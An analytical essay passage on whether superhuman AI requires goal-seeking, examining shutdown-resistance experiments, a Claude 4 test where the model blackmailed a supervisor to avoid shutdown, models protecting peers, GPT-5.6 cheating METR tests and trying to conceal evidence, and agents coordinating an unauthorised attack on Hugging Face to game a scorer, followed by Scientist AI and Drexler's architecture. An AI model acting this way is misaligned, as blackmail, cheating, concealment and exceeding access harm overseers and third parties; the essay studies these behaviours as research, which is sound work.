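Gemini's written reasoning fits this explanation. Whenever Gemini received the warning and didn't comply at once, it wrote that it needed to complete its main task or at least keep its progress. In 89 per cent of those cases, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge.

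The last row of the table is the most informative. The models accepted shutdown once their work was done, like the theorem prover that wants only to finish its current proof. Gemini never resisted when it learned that it would be wiped, as a model imitating the frightened computers of science fiction might have. But developers also train models to follow instructions, and that training could hide a weak preference for survival. The DeepMind team accepts that its results don't rule out such a preference.

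Thorstad discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that helps explain why the wording of the instructions mattered so much. Under Thornley's assumptions, even an agent with no desire to survive tries to prevent its shutdown whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on. It tries to bring about its shutdown whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if it is shut down. In Palisade's original version, a model that stayed on could finish the problems, so a model that wanted to finish them had a reason to resist shutdown. Clearer instructions changed which outcome counted as doing what the user wanted.

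Readers of the DeepMind write-up disagreed about what to call this. One argued that resisting shutdown to finish a task is what instrumental convergence predicts, and that the clearer instructions outweighed the model's reason to resist but did not remove it. This reader added that an instruction can address shutdown, but nobody can write one for every harmful action that might help with a task, and that longer RL tasks will probably strengthen the tendency.

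One of the researchers replied by distinguishing narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because it would interrupt a particular job. In the general kind, RL has made the model tend to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. The researcher thought the narrow kind and instruction-following could together explain all the experiment's results. The first reader saw no difference between the two kinds, arguing that a model that thinks harder will notice that staying on helps with nearly every job.

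Both could be right about future systems. The distinction still matters for the claim that a superintelligence could want nothing, because a model with only the narrow kind has no drive to survive. The experiment found the narrow kind and no clear sign of the general kind.

Thorstad is also cautious about Palisade's results because the study used one kind of task, in which the models could do no significant harm, and most of the persistent resistance came from a single model. He also thinks a real system might have goals that conflict with preserving itself, such as respecting people's preferences, so we can't predict its behavior by considering one goal at a time.

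RL that rewards finished answers is a plausible source of the persistence, but neither group tested the models as they were before RL. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of what the models were trying to do than of how they acquired that aim.

### Behaviour that resembles a story

Other findings look more like imitation. Thorstad recounts a test in which Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

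Solving equations gives a model no practice at blackmail, but it will have come across blackmail plots many times in novels and scripts. The emails in the test also contained all the elements of such a plot. RL may have contributed by making the model more determined to continue its work. Measuring how much would require running the same test on a version from before RL.

Fortune (2026) describes research at the University of California in which models acted to preserve one another, and did so more often when they knew that other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned this from human data, since people protect those they love and sometimes strangers. They also mention "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents".

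A model's tendency to save another model seems more likely to come from imitating people than from RL, because a model that solves problems alone gets no reward for saving another. RL could reward this behaviour if several models worked together for a shared score. Without a test on a model that has never read about people helping each other, the researchers' suggestion remains a conjecture.

Boudry would extend this explanation to deception in general. He thinks language models only appear to deceive, much as a chatbot that declares its undying love only appears to have romantic feelings. He accepts that the appearance alone can be worrying. His view fits the blackmail case fairly well, but it doesn't explain Shen's results, in which the same model broke the rules far more often once training had rewarded it for doing so. It also makes little difference to the supervisor whether the blackmail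 is an imitation.

### Cheating to obtain a score

Much more capable models have behaved similarly. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, had trouble estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids.

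When METR counted cheating as failure, as it usually does, it estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, and leaving out the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

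RL is the most likely source of the cheating, because it reinforces cheating that earns a reward. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Human text may also have supplied some of the ideas, since people write about cheating in examinations. METR's test wasn't designed to separate these influences.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model had tried to conceal misbehaviour, including by trying to get another copy of itself to hide the evidence. The model could have learned this from human data, since people hide their wrongdoing, or from RL, which can teach a model to hide misbehaviour if it loses reward only when someone notices.

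METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. OpenAI avoids training the model on the contents of its written reasoning, so training does less to encourage the model to disguise its intentions there. METR would worry more if later models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Any fall in the rate of bad behaviour during training, including OLMo's, could also reflect better concealment, though OLMo's training on maths and code did not obviously reward hiding anything.

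In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the findings of three investigators who spent a total of six days at OpenAI. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), writes in a summary of the same title for Redwood Research that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent several days trying to get the program that scores the test to accept it.

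About 1,200 agents took part in the test, and each was supposed to work alone. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of the report, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and 700 joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents' motive was to understand how the scorer worked.

The investigators concluded that the agents were trying to get a good mark on the test they had been given. This suggests that a reader of Boudry's essay was wrong to describe the incident as "functional self-preservation". A system trying to get a checker to accept its answer has a reason to study the checker, and these agents did so, even attacking another company in pursuit of this narrow aim.

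The evidence about motive is limited. noze reports spoofing in 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined, so the agents' records aren't entirely reliable. About 500 agents did not join the attack, but some may have had no opportunity.

Nobody has yet established which part of the agents' training was responsible. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to check whether particular RL runs reinforced the misbehaviour. The agents' interest in the scorer makes RL a strong candidate. Human text must have contributed a good deal to their ability to organise themselves by writing messages to each other.

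### Inconsistent mistakes

Despite these incidents, most of the evidence describes RL-trained models doing ordinary work rather than scheming. By the end of its training, OLMo gave no instrumental response to 88 per cent of the tasks in a test designed to elicit such responses. All three models in the DeepMind experiment always accepted shutdown once they had finished their problems. When models do go wrong, they often do so differently on each attempt, which we would not expect from a system with a settled aim.

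Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving models the same question many times, usually at least thirty. They divided the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has high bias. One that picks a different answer each time has high variance. They call the share of the error that comes from variance its incoherence:

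incoherence = variance / error

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science questions, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Among attempts at the same question, longer ones were more incoherent than shorter ones but about equally successful, so the greater difficulty of longer tasks doesn't fully explain the pattern. Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked about being disconnected.

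The errors of the larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than those of the smaller ones on easy questions, but tended to be less coherent on the hardest questions. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a simple optimiser moving step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

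Hägele and colleagues argue that developers have to train a language model to act as an optimiser, because it isn't one before RL. They expect advanced AI to fail more often in ways that resemble industrial accidents than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. If they are right, reward training doesn't easily produce a single-minded agent, and a highly capable model might have no stable goal of its own even after extensive RL.

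Their measure of incoherence, however, compares separate attempts and doesn't test whether the model followed a plan within each one. Suppose a model cheats in 30 per cent of its attempts. If we count cheating as 1 and honest work as 0, with 0 as the target, the average squared error is 0.3. The bias is also 0.3, so bias² is 0.09, and the remaining 0.21 is variance. Incoherence is variance divided by total error, 0.21/0.3, or 70 per cent, even though the model may have followed a careful plan every time it cheated.

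The same calculation gives an incoherence of only about 2 per cent for the model that broke Shen's rule for profit in 97.9 per cent of attempts. Hägele and colleagues worry that in such cases, where there is a serious mismatch between what training rewards and what people want, bias will come to dominate as models improve. They believe their own tasks had no such mismatch. Their results are therefore much stronger evidence against the idea that capable models drift into pursuing strange goals at random than against the idea that RL teaches them to pursue a badly chosen reward.

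### An experiment that would separate the sources

None of these studies changed both the text a model learned from and the rewards it received. Tice and colleagues removed text about AI but did not include RL with verifiable rewards. Shen varied the rewards but gave every model the same pretraining. Someone could combine the two by pretraining one model on ordinary text and another on text without agents, then giving both the same RL on tasks where breaking a rule increases the reward.

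| Source of the behaviour | Model trained on text about agents | Model trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | Misbehaves before RL, and about as often afterwards | Rarely misbehaves, before or after RL |
| Reward alone | Misbehaves much more after RL | Misbehaves more after RL, by about the same amount |
| Text strengthened by reward | Misbehaves much more after RL | Changes little |

The important figure is the difference between the two increases:

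(rate after RL − rate before RL, with the text) − (rate after RL − rate before RL, without it)

If misbehaviour rose from 10 to 70 per cent in the first model and from 5 to 65 per cent in the second, both increases would be 60 points and the difference between them would be zero, so RL would have had its full effect without the text. If misbehaviour in the second model rose only from 5 to 15 per cent, the difference would be 50 points, and most of the effect in the first model would have depended on the text.

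The hardest part would be deciding what to remove. Removing discussion of AI would test whether models copy fictional machines, but the data would still contain many descriptions of people who lie, compete and try to stay alive. Removing those too would leave mostly mathematics, computer code and descriptions of nature. A model trained on that might not understand rules written in English, so the researchers would have to write them in code.

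It might also be worse at the tasks, and a model that can't do a task may never learn that cheating is rewarded. The researchers would need to choose tasks that both models could do about equally well before RL, and repeat each training run several times in case one went unusually well or badly. Shen's model and those of Tice and colleagues were small, so a first version of the experiment wouldn't require the resources of a leading AI company.

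Afterwards, the researchers could interrupt both models during a task and again after it, and offer them extra computing power that no longer earned reward. A model that resisted only during the task would be protecting its work. If the model that had never read about agents resisted after finishing, or kept collecting computing power it couldn't use, RL would have given it the beginnings of a drive that it couldn't have learned by imitation.

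## Whether superhuman ability can be had without the pursuit of goals

Developers could leave out human text and also avoid training on reward. The resulting system might have no goal from which to derive others, but it might not be very capable either. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of future AI systems, thinks it couldn't become superintelligent. His argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) has five steps:

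1. A superintelligence could do things such as founding and running innovative companies for years, or inventing new scientific paradigms, without help.
2. A system that acted at random would almost certainly never manage this, so something must explain how it finds the right actions.
3. Only two explanations work in practice. The system may imitate people who can already do such things, or it may have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfil them. Byrnes calls the second explanation consequentialism.
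4. Imitation can't take a system far beyond what people have already done.
5. Therefore, a superintelligence must rely on consequentialism.

Byrnes expects such a search to be ruthless unless somebody finds a way to prevent it. If its objective is to make a person happy, for example, it may find that forcibly drugging the person works best.

He doesn't expect today's language models to become superintelligent. He thinks either they will keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation and a different kind of AI will overtake them, or somebody will modify them to rely on consequentialism. His conclusion is the same in both cases.

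If Byrnes is right, removing human data is a poor way to get a superintelligence that wants nothing. Of his two routes to ability, only imitation doesn't involve pursuing outcomes, and a model trained without human data has nobody to imitate. It would have to get all its abilities by the other route.

### The sealed box

Byrnes argues that humanity as a whole has gone very far beyond what it was taught, even if individual people rarely do. People invented language, science and industry without training data, using much the same brains as their Stone Age ancestors.

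In the discussion below his essay, he asks whether language models could do the same. He imagines millions of them sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, with no new data coming in, and asks whether the box would contain new sciences and technologies when opened.

The models would need a way to keep what they had learned. They could write notes, but Byrnes doubts notes would be enough. He imagines people who have never heard of linear algebra trying to invent it in one-hour shifts, each leaving notes for the next. An hour is too short to absorb the ideas already in the notes, so nobody could add to them.

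The box would therefore have to change the models' weights, and something would have to select the ideas to train them on. If the models kept whatever seemed right, their errors would accumulate. Byrnes concludes that ideas must be selected by whether they achieve some objective, and that this objective would gradually replace the influence of human text. Suppose the models start with 10 trillion tokens of human text and the box adds a trillion tokens of their own work each year. Human text would make up 10 per cent of the total after 90 years and 1 per cent after 990.

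Some readers thought developers could avoid this. One suggested training the models in good character throughout, so that the share of training spent on this never fell towards zero. The same reader pointed out that people often learn from observations that surprise them, which seems to be neither imitation nor the pursuit of an outcome. Another reader defended Byrnes's two explanations, arguing that researchers have looked for decades without finding a third method that works.

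Learning from surprise matters more than that reply suggests. An astronomer whose eclipse forecast is off by an hour can correct her theory without caring when the eclipse happens. The box can likewise use prediction errors to reject bad ideas without having a preference about what the world should be like. Prediction errors are less useful for judging inventions, because whether a bridge is well designed depends on what somebody wants from it. A box of pure predictors might learn a great deal about its virtual world without building anything there.

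The box is also a stricter test than superintelligence requires. A system could surpass the best people in nearly every field while people still chose its questions and decided what to do with the answers.

### Hard problems and persistence

In the online companion to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether an AI could cure a disease without persisting through obstacles, changing its plans and working out which experiments to run. They argue that this depends on how hard the disease is to cure. They allow that Alzheimer's disease might be cured through simple drug discoveries. They think cancer is more likely to need a deep understanding of biology, though they are unsure. They are most confident about ageing, which they expect only a persistent and strategic AI to cure.

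They also point out that tenacious people and institutions have driven human science and engineering. They cite a computer security test of OpenAI's o1 as an early sign of the same tenacity in machines. o1 showed this kind of persistence in the test although it was trained to solve puzzles generally, not to hack.

Curing ageing would probably take persistence, but the persistence need not come from a desire in the AI. A program that tests ten million compounds in order will continue after nine million failures because it contains a loop. Finding a new approach when the old one fails takes more than a loop, and a system that does this has some agency in the behavioural sense. Even that system could work on one request at a time while a research institute decided each year whether to continue. A medical charity can similarly pursue a cure for a century although none of its staff works there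 for that long.

### Searching only for proofs

A theorem prover can become highly capable without imitating anyone. It searches over chains of formal steps, and a checker determines which are valid. Byrnes could fairly call this consequentialism, since the prover is searching for a particular result. But he says he is happy for ruthless AIs to play chess or design chips, and a prover could be just as limited. It selects strings of symbols by whether they prove the statement, regardless of what happens when somebody reads them.

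No prover can try every chain. If there are ten possible steps at each point, there are 10^50 chains of fifty steps, so the prover has to choose which ones to explore. Yudkowsky and Soares regard such choices as a form of steering, and *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of choosing what to think about and in what order.

Suppose a prover has an hour to prove a theorem. Attacking the theorem directly works 20 per cent of the time, but spending the first twenty minutes on a simpler result raises the chance of proving it to 50 per cent. A good prover will start with the simpler result, which becomes an instrumental goal because it helps to prove the theorem. The prover therefore has some agency after all, but only over how it uses the hour. If the developers also let it rent computers, the same reasoning could lead it to rent as many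 as possible.

Search of this kind can surpass people on problems whose answers are easy to check. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) reports that methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved bounds on mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* says that OpenAI published solutions to more than 300 open mathematical questions in a single day in autumn 2026. But OpenAI's language models learn from human text, so this isn't evidence that a prover could do as well without it.

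The method is harder to use in biology, where, as Zitnik points out, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. A prover that searched only over proofs might be the best in the world at mathematics, but it wouldn't be a superintelligence.

### Learning from measurements of nature

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows that a program can have an impressive ability without imitating people or pursuing outcomes. It learned mainly from protein structures that laboratories had measured. During training, an algorithm searched for weights that gave accurate predictions. The finished network calculates a protein's shape from its sequence of building blocks, without choosing any action in the world.

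AlphaFold doesn't refute Byrnes's claim about companies and scientific paradigms, because it creates neither. But developers could train a much broader predictor on data from telescopes, weather stations and cameras. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that a model that only predicts what a set of cameras will record would be powerful, though not necessarily safe to use for planning. If someone used it to find a plan that would lead to the cameras showing healthy patients, the plan might work by fooling the cameras.

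The same paper assumes that the model never chooses an early prediction to make later ones easier, which would already be steering.

At some point existing measurements will be too few, and somebody will have to make more. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of a physicist who realises halfway through building an apparatus that it needs stronger magnets. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that very good prediction takes planning, and therefore that nobody can build a trustworthy superintelligence that only predicts.

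A program can choose experiments by how much each one should reduce its uncertainty. For a set of theories with probabilities p, uncertainty in bits is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

If two theories are equally likely, H is 1 bit. An experiment that always identifies the right theory reduces H to 0, a gain of 1 bit of information. An experiment that points to the right theory 90 per cent of the time reduces H to about 0.47, a gain of 0.53 bits. If the first costs £10,000 and the second £1,000, the second gives more information for the money.

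This rule selects actions by their expected results, so it brings back some agency. How much depends on how far ahead the program plans. A program that only chooses one experiment from a list has little reason to do anything else. A program that planned twenty years of experiments to minimise its uncertainty at the end would have uses for money, laboratories and its own continued operation.

ARIA's *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026) describes a system called Albert that chooses its own experiments. One part explores, another proposes hypotheses and experiments, and a part called the Director picks the hypothesis to test next. Albert repeats this until it judges that it has found all the laws. That makes Albert an agent in the behavioural sense, even if one of its parts only suggests hypotheses.

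Scientists could take the Director's place. Zitnik envisions people choosing which experiments to pursue while AI keeps checking the hypotheses against the results. This would be slower, but the predictor would still only make predictions.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build a system he calls Scientist AI. It would estimate the probability that statements are true and have no preference about how people used those estimates. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues aim for high intelligence while restricting the other two ingredients of agency, available actions and goal-directedness.

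Training can introduce a preference into a predictor. Suppose a program has to estimate the chance of rain, and the true chance is 30 per cent. Under the usual logarithmic scoring, it does best on average by answering 30 per cent. If its trainers count rainy days twice, its best answer becomes 0.6/1.3, or about 46 per cent. The trainers' choice has shifted its answers towards rain, although the weather is the same.

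Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the most detailed account of the design. The Predictor, Q, tries to match the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach after seeing all the training data:

Q(y | x) ≈ P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the statement in question, x is any information supplied with it, Dₙ is a fixed set of n training examples, and P₀ represents the reasoner's beliefs before seeing them. The design adds several parts around the Predictor:

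- A preparation step called contextualisation labels text with its source, so that "the Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain person wrote this on a certain date.
- The Explainer proposes intermediate statements that might help to answer a question, much like the steps in a sketch of a proof. The Predictor judges how likely each one is.
- The Scaffold is ordinary code that decides what to ask and what to release. It can also search databases and use other tools.
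- The Guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how likely an answer or action is to cause harm, and blocks it if the risk is too high.

Contextualisation matters because how informative a claim is depends on its source. Suppose a drug has a 50 per cent chance of working. A careful researcher has a 90 per cent chance of saying it works if it does, and a 30 per cent chance if it doesn't. If she says it works, the probability that it does rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75 per cent. A salesman would say it works in either case, so his claim leaves the probability at 50 per cent. A model trained only to continue text could learn to repeat the salesman's claim, whereas the Predictor should learn to explain why he made it.

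The Guardrail compares the odds of harm between two cases, one where the system answers and one where it stays silent. If the chance of harm is 1 per cent with an answer and 0.1 per cent without one, the odds are about ten times as high with an answer. The natural logarithm of that ratio is about 2.3, so the system withholds the answer if its operators set the limit at 1.

### Keeping consequences out of training

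Bengio and colleagues forbid any training that favours a Predictor for the effects its answers have once people use them. This rules out ordinary reinforcement learning and, less obviously, picking the version whose forecasts turned out best after publication.

Suppose a system publishes forecasts of whether a bank will fail. If it publishes a 20 per cent chance of failure, most customers leave their money in the bank and the chance is 20 per cent. If it publishes 99 per cent, they withdraw their money and the chance becomes 99 per cent. Both forecasts are accurate, but the second scores better because its outcome is nearly certain. Its average logarithmic penalty is about 0.06, compared with 0.50 for the first. Training the system to reduce this penalty would therefore favour the forecast that makes the bank almost certain to fail.

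Scientist AI would instead be trained to estimate how likely the bank would be to fail given each number the system might publish. When several forecasts would each come true if published, the Scaffold would choose among them by rules that people can inspect. Fornasiere and colleagues say getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is still an open problem.

Even without a reward for steering, training might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that:

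probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those that fit the training data about equally well. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many mistakes that fit together. If a plot needed the Guardrail to miss the danger in twenty separate questions, and each miss had an independent one in ten chance, all twenty would happen once in 10^20 attempts. But a single hidden aim or false belief could cause all twenty mistakes at once. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that harm could be much more common than they estimate if harmful errors line up with directions in which the network can vary without much affecting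 its training score, and they propose experiments to look for this. Until somebody measures C and R, we know from the theorem what would make the design safe, but not how safe it is.

Their case also excludes misuse, honest mistakes and agents built on top of the Predictor. They list what contextualisation must achieve but don't give a finished method for it.

LawZero recently gained the resources to test more of this. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing for training and evaluating the main components. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and they will first be used to monitor other companies' AI agents and block harmful actions.

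### What Scientist AI says about the third premise

Scientist AI is a serious attempt to get great ability without goals, but it depends on human data. Fornasiere and colleagues say that building it requires knowledge at many levels of abstraction, much of which is found in human writing. They handle the goals in that writing by labelling who wrote what, and they don't use reinforcement learning. A model trained by reinforcement learning without human text would be almost the reverse of this design.

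The design offers a possible third explanation of ability, alongside Byrnes's two. The Predictor learns from human writing by working out what facts would explain it, so it could notice something every writer missed. For instance, if two laboratories each published a puzzling result, the Predictor might find one cause that explains both.

Left alone in Byrnes's box, however, the Predictor would soon stop learning, because it runs no experiments and does not seek knowledge beyond what it can deduce from existing data. To learn more, it would need somebody to add new observations to the data and train it again. Bengio and colleagues allow this, and also let the Scaffold use tools if doing so reduces the error on the current question. If a learned component selects the tools, it must be judged by whether predictions improve, not by any effect on the world. They warn that training the Predictor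 itself on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure to pursue goals, which they want to exclude.

The Explainer chooses what to think about, so Yudkowsky and Soares could object that it already steers. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the Explainer may produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, and rely on the Predictor to judge them neutrally. That safeguard would work only if the Explainer couldn't learn which arguments the Predictor wrongly accepts. Scientist AI as a whole would have some agency, most of it in code that people can read.

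### Separating planning from action

Drexler's proposal in his essay for AI Prospects involves many systems with separate jobs. He calls it a "Structured Agency Architecture" and compares it to the way organisations already handle large projects:

1. Planning systems produce several alternative plans, none of which commits anybody to anything.
2. Other systems analyse the plans from different points of view, and people choose one or ask for changes.
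3. Systems that take action carry out particular tasks with limited authority and resources.
4. Assessment systems observe the results and report to everyone involved, who can then revise the plan.

Drexler would limit each AI system's authority in a project but not its intelligence, and thinks that in every role, "the smarter the system, the better". If the project were to build a hospital, one system might propose three designs while another estimates their costs and fire risks. The health authority would choose a design. A purchasing system could then order steel up to a fixed budget, and a separate system would check what arrived.

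The project as a whole pursues an outcome, and the purchasing system pursues a smaller one. But if the design worked, no single system would need to want the hospital built, and none would have a reason to continue once its task was over. The project would then have superhuman ability and goals, but no drives.

Much would depend on how developers trained the parts. If they rewarded the planning system for getting its plans approved by people, it could learn to make its preferred plan look safer than the others. If they rewarded it for how well the finished hospitals performed, it could learn to influence everything that happened along the way. Keeping the jobs separate in use doesn't help much if training rewards one system for controlling the rest.

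Drexler's architecture doesn't require developers to remove human data, and removing it would make many of its jobs harder. For example, a system can't plan a good hospital without knowing what patients and nurses need.

### What one workable design would prove

Drexler offers this architecture as one way to build highly capable systems that stay under control. If it worked, it would refute the claim that every sufficiently capable system is dangerous.

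The logic is sound, but Drexler's architecture and Scientist AI are both still unfinished proposals. Drexler argues that his architecture would scale to superintelligence, but says he hasn't supplied detailed designs for different scales or for particular ways it might fail. The two proposals make it harder to argue that a safe design is impossible, but they don't establish that one will work.

Many of the people Drexler disagrees with also claim less than he suggests. Byrnes expects a ruthless superintelligence "by default", meaning unless somebody invents new techniques. He could accept that a safe design is possible and still expect companies to build something else, so a single example of a safe design wouldn't refute his prediction.

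### Whether a passive system would stay passive

People have strong reasons to turn a system that answers questions into one that acts. In his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that agents would be worth more to their owners because they don't have to wait for people, and would become more intelligent because they can choose what to calculate, look up and learn from next.

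Waiting for human approval can slow a machine more than people might expect. A machine that takes three seconds per step finishes a 200-step job in ten minutes. If a person has to spend five minutes approving each step, the approvals add nearly seventeen hours. Some work leaves no time for approval at all. *But how likely are we to create a dangerous paperclipper whilst aiming for something else?* quotes a passage that mentions trading programs, which make decisions in fractions of a second. The passage concludes that systems built only to answer questions are unlikely to stay that way for long.

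In a 2022 report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith suggested that training a system to plan and act may be the most efficient way to give it some useful abilities. He added that planning may also emerge as an unintended by-product of training a sophisticated system. Unintended planning would be a problem for Scientist AI. But even if Scientist AI's design worked perfectly, a rival might find it more efficient to train an agent.

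LawZero's own plans suggest that the pressure to build agents is real. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that LawZero is now researching ways to extend the design to agents, which the safety case doesn't cover.

Supporters of these designs reasonably reply that the whole system can act without every part of it having goals. Bengio and colleagues would have code or people act while the Predictor stayed neutral. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* shares janus's view that predictors don't seem to have instrumental goals of their own, and adds that they are highly capable and that companies already find them valuable. It warns that the usual further training can damage some of their useful properties, such as giving well-judged probabilities.

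A commenter on *Using predictors in corrigible systems* agreed that predictors are much safer, but expected people to build agents out of them because agents can divide problems into parts and work without supervision. The commenter thought an agent built around a predictor would still be easier to align with human wishes than any other realistic kind of agent. If so, commercial pressure would turn passive systems into agents without necessarily giving them drives.

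People can also decide to accept the delay. A hospital might require a doctor to approve every prescription, and a government might require a person to approve the actions of any AI that controls a power station. Such rules are easiest to keep where mistakes are obvious and serious, and hardest where a competitor can gain by ignoring them.

The same pressure would apply to a model trained without human data. The owners of a theorem prover, for example, could connect it to a program that rents computers, or reward it for solving as many problems as possible over a year. Such a model might be harder to turn into a general assistant than one that can read instructions, but its owners could teach it to read.
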